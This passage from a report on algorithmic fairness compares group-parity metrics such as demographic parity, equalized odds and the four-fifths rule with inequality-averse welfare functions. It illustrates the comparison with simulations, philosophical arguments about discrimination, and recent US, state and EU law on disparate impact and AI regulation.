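Fuster and colleagues come closer to the welfare standard than an audit of error rates would, because they ask whether each borrower becomes better off. However, they used models fitted to real mortgage records rather than a lender's live system, and an interest rate only partly measures what a mortgage does for a family. For example, a household that pays half a point more may keep its home for 30 years, while one that is refused a loan continues to rent.

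### Fewer places, wider gaps

Moon and colleagues tested their theory that gaps between groups widen as help becomes scarce. They built risk scores from two sets of real records and simulated who would get a place as the number of places fell. The cancer score ranks 135,482 American breast cancer patients by their predicted risk of dying within five years, and the child welfare score ranks 583 families served by a Toronto agency. Selection favours the group with the higher average risk, which is black patients in the cancer data and families in inner Toronto in the child welfare data.

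| Share of everyone who gets a place | Black and white patients | Ratio | Inner and outer Toronto | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 83.1% and 73.9% | 1.1 | 78.3% and 73.5% | 1.1 |
| 45% | 58.7% and 43.1% | 1.4 | 49.7% and 42.9% | 1.2 |
| 25% | 37.3% and 23.3% | 1.6 | 32.6% and 21.5% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 8.8% and 4.5% | 2.0 | 9.1% and 3.2% | 2.8 |

As places become scarcer, the ratio between black and white patients' rates keeps rising, but the difference grows from 9 points when three quarters of patients get a place to 16 points at 45%, then shrinks to 4 points at 5%. An auditor who defines demographic parity as a small difference would therefore think the system fairest when it is most selective. Moon and colleagues prefer the ratio because differences between small percentages are always small, and a group whose chances are a fraction of another's will experience the system as closed.

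A rising ratio of black to white patients' access to treatment can still be good for welfare. In the cancer records, 10.7% of the black patients and 5.5% of the white patients died of the disease within five years, a ratio of 2.0. The access ratio is also 2.0 when there are places for one patient in twenty, and it is lower when there are more places. If treatment does most for those in greatest danger, a welfare evaluator would want the widest ratio in the table.

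The Toronto figures need more caution. At the 5% level only about 16 inner-city families and 13 others are selected, so a few families could change the ratio a great deal. The target is also an odd one. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified 37,201 case notes by whether they recorded progress towards the family's goals, and a family's risk is the share of its notes classified as recording none. A family whose caseworker writes thorough notes about small successes will therefore look safer than one whose caseworker is too busy to mention them. It is also uncertain which group the ratio favours, because extra attention from a child welfare agency may support some families and subject others to surveillance.

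Moon and colleagues suggest that agencies report the ratio across a range of budgets. They also propose giving equal priority to everyone above some cut-off and drawing lots among them. In the cancer table, if the top 25% of patients drew lots for places covering 5% of everyone, each would have a one-in-five chance. About 7.5% of black patients and 4.7% of white patients would be treated, and the ratio would drop from 2.0 to 1.6. But patients in the top 5%, who would be certain of a place under strict ranking, would have only that same one-in-five chance. Black patients as a group and the patients most likely to die would both lose places.

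### Target, capacity and measure

An auditor has to check the target first, because a parity test that uses the system's own target cannot detect that the target is wrong. The health score would have passed such a test no matter how accurate it was. In Amsterdam, the only recorded target was officials' opinions of past cases, so a model with equal error rates might still have reproduced prejudice in those opinions.

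The results also hold only for a particular number of places. Smart Check's threshold came from data in which over half the cases merited investigation, and it flagged too many people when the city applied it to ordinary applicants. If a cancer programme had room for three quarters of patients, an audit would find black patients only 1.1 times as likely as white patients to get a place. We could infer little from that about the programme after a budget cut.

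How large a gap looks, or which group it appears to hurt, depends on the choice of measure. None of these audits measured how a place in the health programme, a fraud investigation or a loan affected the people who received it. If a hospital drew lots among patients between the 90th and 97th percentiles instead of ranking them, it could compare those who got a place with those who didn't and find out whether the programme helps, whether it helps black and white patients equally, and whether the sickest gain most.

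## What wrongs can a parity test catch that a welfare function misses?

Suppose an employer has two jobs and four applicants, all equally able to do the work. Each applicant has resources of 10, and a job raises that to 30. Two applicants belong to Group 0 and two to Group 1. In Easton the employer hires both members of Group 0. In Weston the employer hires one person from each group.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap between group averages | Equally distributed equivalent at ε = 1 |
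|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easton | 30 and 30 | 10 and 10 | 20 | 17.3 |
| Weston | 10 and 30 | 10 and 30 | 0 | 17.3 |

Both towns end up with two people on 10 and two on 30, so they get the same score whatever the value of ε. The same is true of any other formula that satisfies the symmetry axiom, under which only the levels people reach affect the score. Demographic parity and equal opportunity both distinguish the towns, because Easton's employer hires all the qualified members of Group 0 and none from Group 1. Predictive parity does not, since everyone hired in either town can do the job.

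A defender of the welfare standard can reply that the table leaves out some harms. If exclusion humiliates Group 1 or discourages its children from studying, Easton would score lower on a fuller measure of welfare. Exclusion often does such harm in real towns. But this reply makes the objection to Easton's employer depend on those later effects, and many philosophers think the hiring would be wrong even without them.

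### Wrongs without losses

In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, an employer fires a woman out of dislike for women. She finds a better-paid job and believes the employer's story that her work was poor. Nobody learns the truth, and the firing doesn't add to the disadvantages of women in general. The firing is an improvement under any welfare function that includes her income, yet it still seems wrong.

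Eidelson (2015) argues that some discrimination is wrong in itself because the way the decision is made disrespects the victim as a person. Respect requires a decision-maker to find out what people's interests are and to give them the same weight as anyone else's, unless there is a good reason not to. An employer who discounts a woman's interest in her job because she is a woman violates this requirement, whatever happens to her afterwards.

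A decision system has no attitudes, but the people who build it choose whose data to collect and which mistakes to tolerate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness, the philosophers Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. A hospital that never checks whether its cancer model works for black patients may be indifferent to them even if no one there dislikes them.

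Equal consideration can also be expressed through claims. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in the respects that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race or sex. Easton's four applicants have equal claims to the jobs. A lottery among all four would give each an even chance of a job, and one time in six both jobs would go to Group 0. If the employer never considered Group 1, both jobs would also go to Group 0, but Group 1's members would have had no chance. The resources in the table are the same in both cases, so the principle is about more than outcomes.

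Hellman (2020) thinks sorting people is wrong when it demeans them, and discusses a broader theory by Sophia Moreau. Moreau thinks discrimination can fail to treat people as equals in three ways. It can subordinate them, deny them basic goods, or infringe their freedom to make decisions about their lives without having to treat their race or sex as an obstacle. An inequality-averse welfare function would count the loss of basic goods, but it would miss the other two wrongs unless the evaluator could measure them.

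Many non-welfarists also deny that gains to some people can cancel a wrong to others. For example, a restaurant owner might reject an applicant because the customers are racist, and hire an equally poor applicant of the race they prefer. The distribution of wages is the same whichever applicant gets the job, so the customers' slight extra pleasure raises the welfare score at any finite ε. An evaluator can refuse to count that pleasure, but only by judging which pleasures are legitimate, and the welfare function does not supply that judgement.

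Some philosophers defend the opposing view. *Private Discrimination* (2006) holds that discrimination is bad because of its consequences, which matter more the worse off the people affected are. This is close to a welfare function with ε above zero. Philosophers who hold such views can say that the employer who fired the woman has a bad character but did nothing wrong. Or they can defend a strict rule against discrimination by arguing that employers who judged case by case would do more harm overall. The second answer would let an evaluator who cares only about welfare support routine parity checks.

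Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, considers accounts that explain the wrong of discrimination by harm, disrespect or unequal social relations. Each explains some classic cases but explains algorithmic discrimination less well, and the prospects for any single-factor account look bleak. If that is right, we should not expect a welfare score or any one parity metric to detect every wrong.

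### Can a value besides welfare make everyone worse off?

Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argue against giving such wrongs a weight of their own. They prove that any method of judging policies that depends on something besides individuals' utilities will sometimes prefer a policy that makes everybody worse off.

The Easton example can illustrate the proof. Two different histories could leave each of the four people with the same resources. In the first, the employer drew lots and Group 0 happened to win both jobs. In the second, the employer hired Group 0 out of secret contempt for Group 1. An evaluator who cares about disrespect prefers the lottery. If contempt takes 1 off this evaluator's score, the lottery scores 17.3 and the contemptuous hiring scores 16.3.

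If everyone in the contempt history gets an extra 0.5, all four people, including the two rejected applicants, are better off than under the lottery. The evaluator still prefers the lottery, because the equally distributed equivalent rises to 17.9 but the deduction lowers the score to 16.9. The same conflict arises with a smaller deduction if the extra amount is also smaller.

The last step assumes that the score changes smoothly as people get slightly more of some good, a condition that Kaplow and Shavell (2004) state in a reply to critics. An evaluator can therefore avoid the conclusion by using disrespect only to break ties. Such an evaluator would prefer the lottery when everyone's resources are the same under both options, but would switch to the other option if it gave each person one cent more.

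Another reply is to broaden what counts as utility. If people have an interest in not being discriminated against, even when they never find out, then the two histories differ in welfare and the theorem no longer applies. Kaplow and Shavell could accept this, because the theorem doesn't limit utility to money. But then it is hard to explain why this interest deserves weight without appealing to the fact that discrimination is wrong, which the reply was supposed to explain.

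A defender of non-welfare values can also accept the theorem and ask how often it matters. The theorem guarantees some situation in which the evaluator makes everyone worse off. But real choices between decision systems nearly always leave somebody worse off whichever system is chosen, so unanimity gives no guidance. An evaluator could count disrespect as a reason in ordinary cases and drop it when the victims, knowing all the facts, would rather have the gift. This departs from a fixed formula, but it fits the idea that the complaint belongs to the victims, who can waive it.

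The theorem also doesn't rule out preferring Weston to Easton. One member of Group 1 does better in Weston and one member of Group 0 does better in Easton, so there is no unanimous preference to override. An evaluator can prefer Weston by looking only at each person's utility and group. Rigid parity constraints are more vulnerable to the theorem. When the lender in the earlier example had to equalise approval rates, it approved nobody, which made both groups and itself worse off. Parfit's levelling-down objection applies to this case for the same reason.

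### Do parity metrics detect these wrongs?

Even if discrimination is wrong apart from its effects, the usual metrics might not measure that wrong. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests eleven statistical criteria on a clearly fair predictor. Each person gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and goes at random into one of two rooms. Room A has 12 people whose coins have a 75% chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 12.5% chance. Room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. The predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above half. If the coins land heads as often as their labels indicate, the results are as follows.

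| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 50% | 50% |
| Coins predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| Landed tails, but predicted heads | 30% | 40% |
| Landed heads, but predicted tails | 10% | 40% |
| Predicted heads, and landed heads | 75% | 60% |

In Hedden's example, the predictor violates demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, although the base rates are equal. It ignores the rooms, and no other method would predict better. The violations arise only because Room B's coins are closer to a toss-up. Hedden concludes that none of the eleven criteria except calibration within groups is necessary for fairness.

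In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply arguing that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. Other critics object that the rooms in Hedden's example have no history of oppression. Hedden accepts this difference but answers that one fair predictor that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary for fairness.

The example holds the quality of the information fixed, but in real systems people can choose to improve it. Suppose the rooms were races, and Room B's coins looked like toss-ups only because a bank had never bothered to collect better records about black applicants. A gap in error rates would then reveal a failure that perfect calibration hides. But the same gap can arise without any failure, as it does with the coin predictor, so an auditor who finds one has to ask what caused it.

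Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues more directly that unequal false positive rates don't wrong anyone. In Long's example, a teacher marks two sections of a class. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while Section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, two of them mistaken, and 20 Bs in Section 2, four of them mistaken, so 80% of the Bs are correct in both sections. But 10% of the students who deserved an A in Section 1 got a B, compared with 40% in Section 2.

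Filbert, who deserved an A in Section 2, complains of having been four times as likely to get the wrong grade as a student who deserved an A in Section 1. Long replies that a B carried a 20% risk of error in either section, so Filbert has no reason to prefer Section 1. Long argues that if a gap in error rates gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, it gives nobody grounds to complain that their group was treated unfairly.

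Whether this answers Filbert depends on how the teacher keeps both sections at 80%. If the teacher ignores the sections, the same paper would get a B in either one, and Long is right. In that case, the strong papers in Section 2 just happen to look weaker. But the teacher might instead give borderline papers in Section 2 a B because good papers are rarer there. Filbert's paper might then have earned an A in Section 1, which gives him a good reason to prefer that section. Calibrated systems can do the same if they use group membership or features that reveal it.

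Long also argues that equalising false positive rates is sometimes the wrong remedy. Suppose officials gave cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants would have the higher false positive rate, as they did with COMPAS, and equalising the rates would make it harder for them to get the money. Long thinks decision thresholds should depend on how much each kind of mistake harms the people affected, so a higher threshold for detaining black defendants is justified if jail does more damage to them and their communities. This brings fairness close to the welfare approach, in which the planner sets cut-offs according to how much the decisions affect people.

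Long and Hedden accept that a violated metric can be a symptom of unfairness. Hellman suggests comparing each group's ratio of false positives to false negatives, since it may indicate how a decision-maker weighs the two mistakes for that group. In ProPublica's records, COMPAS produced about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among black defendants, and about 0.8 among white defendants. Differences in base rates can also produce such a gap, so Hellman treats the gap only as a reason to look further.

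Parity statistics can provide evidence of bias that no welfare score can. If Easton's employer hires both members of Group 0 once, a fair lottery is a plausible explanation. But if the same thing happens in each of ten rounds with new and equally able applicants, the chance that a fair lottery would produce that result is about one in 60 million. The welfare score would be the same as if the employer had hired one person from each group every time. Kasy, who treats bias as one mechanism behind inequality, could use this evidence too.

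### Welfare weights for groups

The simplest way to combine the standards is to give up symmetry and weight people by group, as in Rambachan and colleagues' model. Suppose ε = 1 and each member of Group 1 counts 1.25 times as much as each member of Group 0. Weston then scores higher than Easton. But a third town, where both jobs go to Group 1, scores higher still, though it is as far from parity as Easton. Fixed weights can represent a debt owed to a group for past wrongs, but not the idea that groups should be equal.

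Baumann, Hertweck and co-authors, in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, keep the comparison between groups but apply it to the effects of decisions. An evaluator specifies how much each decision benefits or harms people, which groups to compare, and whether some people have a stronger claim than others. The last choice is a rule for the groups' average benefits:

- **Equality** requires the averages to be the same.
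- **Maximin** picks the system with the highest average for the worst-off group.
- **Priority** adds up the averages, after multiplying that of the worst-off group by a number k above 1.
- **Sufficiency** requires every group's average to reach a minimum.

A hypothetical cancer drug illustrates the difference. Over the next year, an untreated patient loses 0.4 years of healthy life to the disease. A treated patient loses nothing if there are no side effects, and 0.8 years if there are. Treatment therefore helps on average only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%, and the hospital uses that as its cut-off. Minority patients are more likely to have side effects because the clinical trials included too few people like them, so the hospital treats a smaller share of that group. Demographic parity would require it to treat more of them. But a patient with a 40% chance of avoiding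 side effects loses 0.48 years on average with the drug and 0.4 without it, so maximin would leave that patient untreated.

Baumann and colleagues also suggest a mixed rule that requires equal averages as long as no group ends up worse off than it would without a fairness requirement. (The paper prints "better off", evidently by mistake, since the rule is meant to prevent levelling down.) Individuals within a group can still end up worse off under this rule.

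In the hiring example, the group averages are 30 and 10 in Easton and 20 and 20 in Weston. Weston ranks higher under all four rules, with k = 2 for priority and a minimum of 15 for sufficiency. But a town with values of 1 and 39 in each group would rank equal to Weston, because its group averages are also 20. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that comparing averages can hide differences within groups.

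### Counting inequality between groups for more

Fleurbaey, Moramarco and Peragine (2024), in *Measuring inequality and welfare when some inequalities matter more than others*, avoid this problem with two degrees of inequality aversion. Let ε_W apply within groups and ε_B between them, with ε_B at least as large. (They write ω and β.) For n groups of m people each, the score is

$$W = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} y_{jk}^{\,1-\varepsilon_W}\right)^{\frac{1-\varepsilon_B}{1-\varepsilon_W}}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon_B}}.$$

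The evaluator first finds each group's equally distributed equivalent, using ε_W, and then finds the equivalent of those group figures, using ε_B. When the two parameters are equal, the formula reduces to Atkinson's. With ε_W = 1 and ε_B = 2, Easton's groups have equivalents of 30 and 10, which combine to 15. Weston's groups both have an equivalent of 17.3, so the town's equivalent is also 17.3.

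| ε within groups | ε between groups | Easton | Weston |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 17.3 | 18.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 15.0 | 17.3 |

The last row also shows how much an evaluator would give up for equality between groups. If the jobs in Weston raised people to 22.5 instead of 30, the two towns would tie at 15. An evaluator with these parameters would therefore accept a fall in total resources from 80 to 65 to have one person hired from each group. Someone who finds that excessive can choose a smaller difference between the parameters.

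This score always rises when one person gets more and no one gets less, so an evaluator who uses it will never recommend levelling down. But it can fall when a richer person gives money to a poorer one, which violates the Pigou–Dalton principle. Suppose Group 1 has people with incomes of 10 and 22, and Group 0 has people with incomes of 20 and 60. If the person with 22 gives 1 to the person with 20, both end up with 21. With the parameters in the last row, the score falls from 20.8 to 20.6, because money has left the poorer group. A poor member of a rich group can fairly object that their poverty counts for less.

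Fleurbaey and colleagues scored American incomes from 1970 to 2014 with ε_W = 0.5 and ε_B = 1. The score fell between 2000 and 2002, although average income rose, as did a score that ignored inequality within ethnic groups. In a comparison of four European countries in 2005, Spain had the most income inequality overall but the least between groups defined by sex, birthplace and parents' education and occupation, so its ranking depended on ε_W.

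All these combinations depend on which groups the evaluator lists. Suppose the two people hired in Weston are men and the two rejected are women. The gap between the racial groups is still zero, but the gap between the sexes is 20. If the evaluator groups people by sex, Weston's score in the last row drops to 15. Baumann and colleagues suggest including a group only if membership plausibly helps to cause the inequality, and they warn that moral judgements become harder as the list grows. A longer list would still not show whether Easton's employer chose by lottery or out of contempt, because each person ends up with the same resources in both cases.

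## What do laws and regulators test for?

The employer in Easton, who hired both members of Group 0 and nobody from Group 1, could face two kinds of claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law against discrimination at work. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that excludes one group more than another without a good enough business reason. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending harm.

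The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case against a power company that required a high school education or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements shut out black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress later wrote the idea into the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department, sets out the steps a court follows:

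1. The workers show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the workers can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The first step compares selection rates, as demographic parity does. The second allows a gap if merit justifies it. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the central question is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. Kasy's objection applies here because the employer still chooses the goal and the court checks only whether the tool serves it.

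### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain a rule of thumb for comparing selection rates. Officials divide each group's rate by the highest rate of any group, and they generally treat a result below four fifths as evidence of disparate impact.

In this report's first numerical example, a system selected 50 of 100 applicants in Group 0 and 32 of 100 in Group 1. The ratio of the selection rates is 32/50, or 0.64, which is below 0.8, so the system fails even though it satisfies equalized odds. The employer could reach 0.8 by selecting eight more people from Group 1 or ten fewer from Group 0, though the second option would help nobody.

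The ratio also depends on whether one counts passes or failures. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a background check, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, well above four-fifths, but people in the second group fail five times as often. The ratio can also change with the number of places available. In Moon and colleagues' cancer simulation, the ratio of white to black patients' selection rates was 0.89 when 75% of patients got a place and 0.51 when 5% did. The four-fifths rule covers jobs, not medical treatment, but a hiring score with the same pattern would pass at a firm that hires most applicants and fail at one that hires few.

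New York City has a law based on the same ratio. Since July 2023, employers who use automated hiring tools have had to get an independent audit each year and publish the results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant could cite the ratio in court.

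Few employers publish audit reports or notices to applicants. Wright and co-authors, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 students check 391 employers, and they found 18 reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so the researchers could not tell how many of the rest were breaking it. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

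### The federal retreat since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* reports.

The order has had its clearest effect on Title VI of the same 1964 act, which forbids discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, including many hospitals and universities. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules that December. The Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June, and the Department of Education has issued a matching rule. The Labor Department followed in July, according to HR Dive (2026), and so did the health department, according to LeadingAge (2026). Individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so nobody else can enforce that protection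 once the agencies stop. Before the change, a patient passed over by a biased health score could have complained to the health department on this ground.

In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule in April 2026 that drops disparate impact from its enforcement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports a 90-day delay before the rule took effect.

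Employment law is harder to change because the test is in the statute. In September 2025, the EEOC told its investigators to close every pending charge that rested on disparate impact (Dorsey & Whitney, 2025). In an opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel declared the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional. The office argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear a lawsuit will adjust their results by race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the results was discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using them.

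The office reads disparate impact as only a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination, and says courts should presume that tests and other requirements are job related. The worry about incentives is reasonable, because a firm could respond by rejecting ten more people from Group 0. But résumé software can learn a useless pattern from old records without anyone at the firm intending it, and a test for hidden intent would usually miss that.

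The EEOC planned to finish withdrawing the interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review. None of this repeals Title VII. The law firm Reed Smith says the June opinion is a statement of executive policy and does not by itself change the law. Former officials point out that private lawyers and state governments can still bring claims, so employers have a reason to keep calculating the ratio.

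### What states and the European Union require

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The new law, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, drops that duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and focuses on disclosure. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). People who receive an adverse decision can correct wrong data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider it. The privacy group EPIC objects that many industries are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

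Other states still test for discriminatory effects. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whatever their intentions. California rules from October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems and treat an employer's own bias testing as relevant evidence.

The EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The Act specifies no parity metric or threshold. Public bodies, and lenders that score individuals, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system. They must list the groups it is likely to affect, the harms those groups might suffer, and how they will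 respond if the harms occur. A person who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

Most of this does not apply yet. The high-risk requirements were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products (Leaseurope, 2026). The amendment also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). That could help agencies that cannot run parity tests because they have no data on ethnicity.

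### Does anyone apply a welfare test?

None of these rules requires regulators to estimate whether people are better off with a decision system than without it. The closest US equivalent to such a requirement is the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair practices. The commission must show a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. It used this power in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system wrongly matched customers to suspected shoplifters. Staff followed, searched or publicly accused some of these customers, and the company accepted a five-year ban on using the technology. The commission's test resembles a welfare calculation at ε = 0 because it gives no extra weight to injuries to poor customers.

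Public appraisal comes closer to the welfare approach. British officials can apply the distributional weights described earlier, and under the restored American circular, agencies should describe separately who gains and who loses from a regulation. But officials use these methods mainly for spending programmes and regulations. A tax office might use weights to appraise the purchase of a new computer system but never apply them to whom the software selects for audit.

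Canada has required its federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment since 2020. Officials answer a questionnaire about the project, including its likely effects on people's rights, health and finances and how easily those effects could be reversed. The resulting score places the system on one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review and a human making the final decision. A department with enough safeguards can deduct 15% from its score. The questionnaire measures how much is at stake before the system has affected anyone, so two benefit systems could get the same score even if one turns away far more people who need the money.

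Parity tests appeal to regulators for practical reasons. The four-fifths rule needs only four numbers, the applicants and the hires in each group. An employer can calculate the ratio before an inspector does, and a judge can apply it without deciding how much a dollar matters to a poor family. A welfare test of the same employer would require the causal estimates described earlier, and somebody would have to choose ε. That choice might not last long, since the American distributional weights were short-lived.

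The ratio is convenient, but it treats a gap in selection rates for a summer job the same as an equal gap for a career, and it leaves out whether the rejected applicants found other work. It also doesn't protect poor members of the group with the higher rate. Even the small amount of data it needs is at risk. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex, according to Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* (2026).

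### Regulation with and without disclosure

Rambachan and colleagues treat the question of whether regulators need parity tests as a welfare problem. In their model, private firms make the decisions, and some discriminate by undervaluing the work of people in the disadvantaged group, as Becker's prejudiced employers did. The regulator cannot tell which firms discriminate or which features of an applicant predict good work. It can only forbid firms from using certain features.

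Suppose the regulator bans the use of race, and a firm values a Group 1 worker's output at half its true worth. In the firm's city, 80% of applicants from the north and 20% from the south belong to Group 1. Applicants with a certificate produce 0.8 on average and those without one produce 0.6, wherever they live. Under the ban, the firm multiplies each applicant's expected output by the average value it puts on people with the same recorded features. The last column assumes that Group 1 makes up 40% of people with certificates and 60% of those without.

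| Applicant | Expected output | Firm's score if it may use addresses | Firm's score if it may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| South, certificate | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| North, certificate | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| South, no certificate | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| North, no certificate | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

If the firm can use addresses, it prefers southerners without a certificate to northerners with one, but without addresses it ranks applicants exactly as a fair firm would. Another company may have a good reason to look at addresses, perhaps because its drivers start work at night from a southern depot, and a ban would make its predictions worse. Rambachan and colleagues call this the flexibility trade-off. They conclude that the best rules without disclosure resemble existing law. These rules ban the use of group membership, as in disparate treatment, and limit features that firms could use to screen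 a group out, as in disparate impact. Some discrimination always remains if prejudice is strong enough to change some firms' rankings.

Algorithms change the result if firms must disclose their training data, training procedure and decision rule. The regulator can then see that addresses predict merit at the second firm but not at the first. It lets each firm use every feature that predicts merit at that firm, except group membership, and discriminating firms then make the same decisions as fair ones. Disclosing only the decision rule does not help, because the regulator would see that a firm uses addresses but not why. By this reasoning, New York's published ratios are a weak tool, since they reveal even less. The EU comes closer to full disclosure, because its AI Act lets authorities obtain training data and, under stricter conditions, source code.

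The result depends on strong assumptions. Among people with the same predictive features, the two groups must have the same average merit. The firms' data must reveal true merit, which rules out biased performance reviews and a target as misleading as medical cost. Firms must obey the bans in good faith. The regulator must want only what a fair firm would do. If fewer members of Group 1 have certificates because their schools were worse, this regulator accepts the resulting gap in jobs. The similarity to existing law therefore depends heavily on the regulator's modest aims.

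### Separate cut-offs and less discriminatory alternatives

Under the equity-irrelevance result, a planner who gives extra weight to the disadvantaged group would train an accurate model and set that group a lower cut-off. American employers cannot legally do either in full. Using race as a feature is disparate treatment, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The EEOC's withdrawal of its affirmative action guidelines took effect in July 2026, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer rely on them as a defence for voluntary preferences.

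Atkinson's function partly avoids the obstacle, because an employer who gave priority to poorer applicants would not be classifying anyone by race. But the Office of Legal Counsel contends that even a neutral rule is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance.

At the third step of a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff can show that a less discriminatory alternative would also meet the employer's needs. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each group and 50 jobs, and two résumé models that ignore race would each pick 40 productive people. One model picks 33 people from Group 0 and 17 from Group 1, a ratio of 0.52. The other picks 27 and 23, a ratio of 0.85, so it is a less discriminatory alternative. Such pairs exist because many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, cites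 research showing that there is room to improve fairness whenever a model is less accurate than its data allow. Liu, Molinari and Velez's method for finding a more accurate and no less fair replacement could help a plaintiff prove that such an alternative exists.

This helps only where the alternative costs the employer nothing. The Office of Legal Counsel would require plaintiffs to prove that an alternative is equally effective, including in cost, and would side with the employer wherever equal effectiveness is reasonably debatable. Most changes a welfare evaluator would want cost the decision-maker something. Effectiveness also depends on the target, and Cofone stresses that accuracy is always relative to an output that somebody chose. If a health insurer's legitimate goal is to predict cost, it could correctly say that a score predicting illness is less effective than one predicting cost.

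The office's opinion also leaves employers in an awkward position. An employer who refuses an equally effective model with a smaller racial gap gives a court grounds to suspect discrimination. But an employer who trains a hundred models and picks the one with the smallest gap has acted to alter racial balance, which the same opinion describes as discrimination against the people who lose places.
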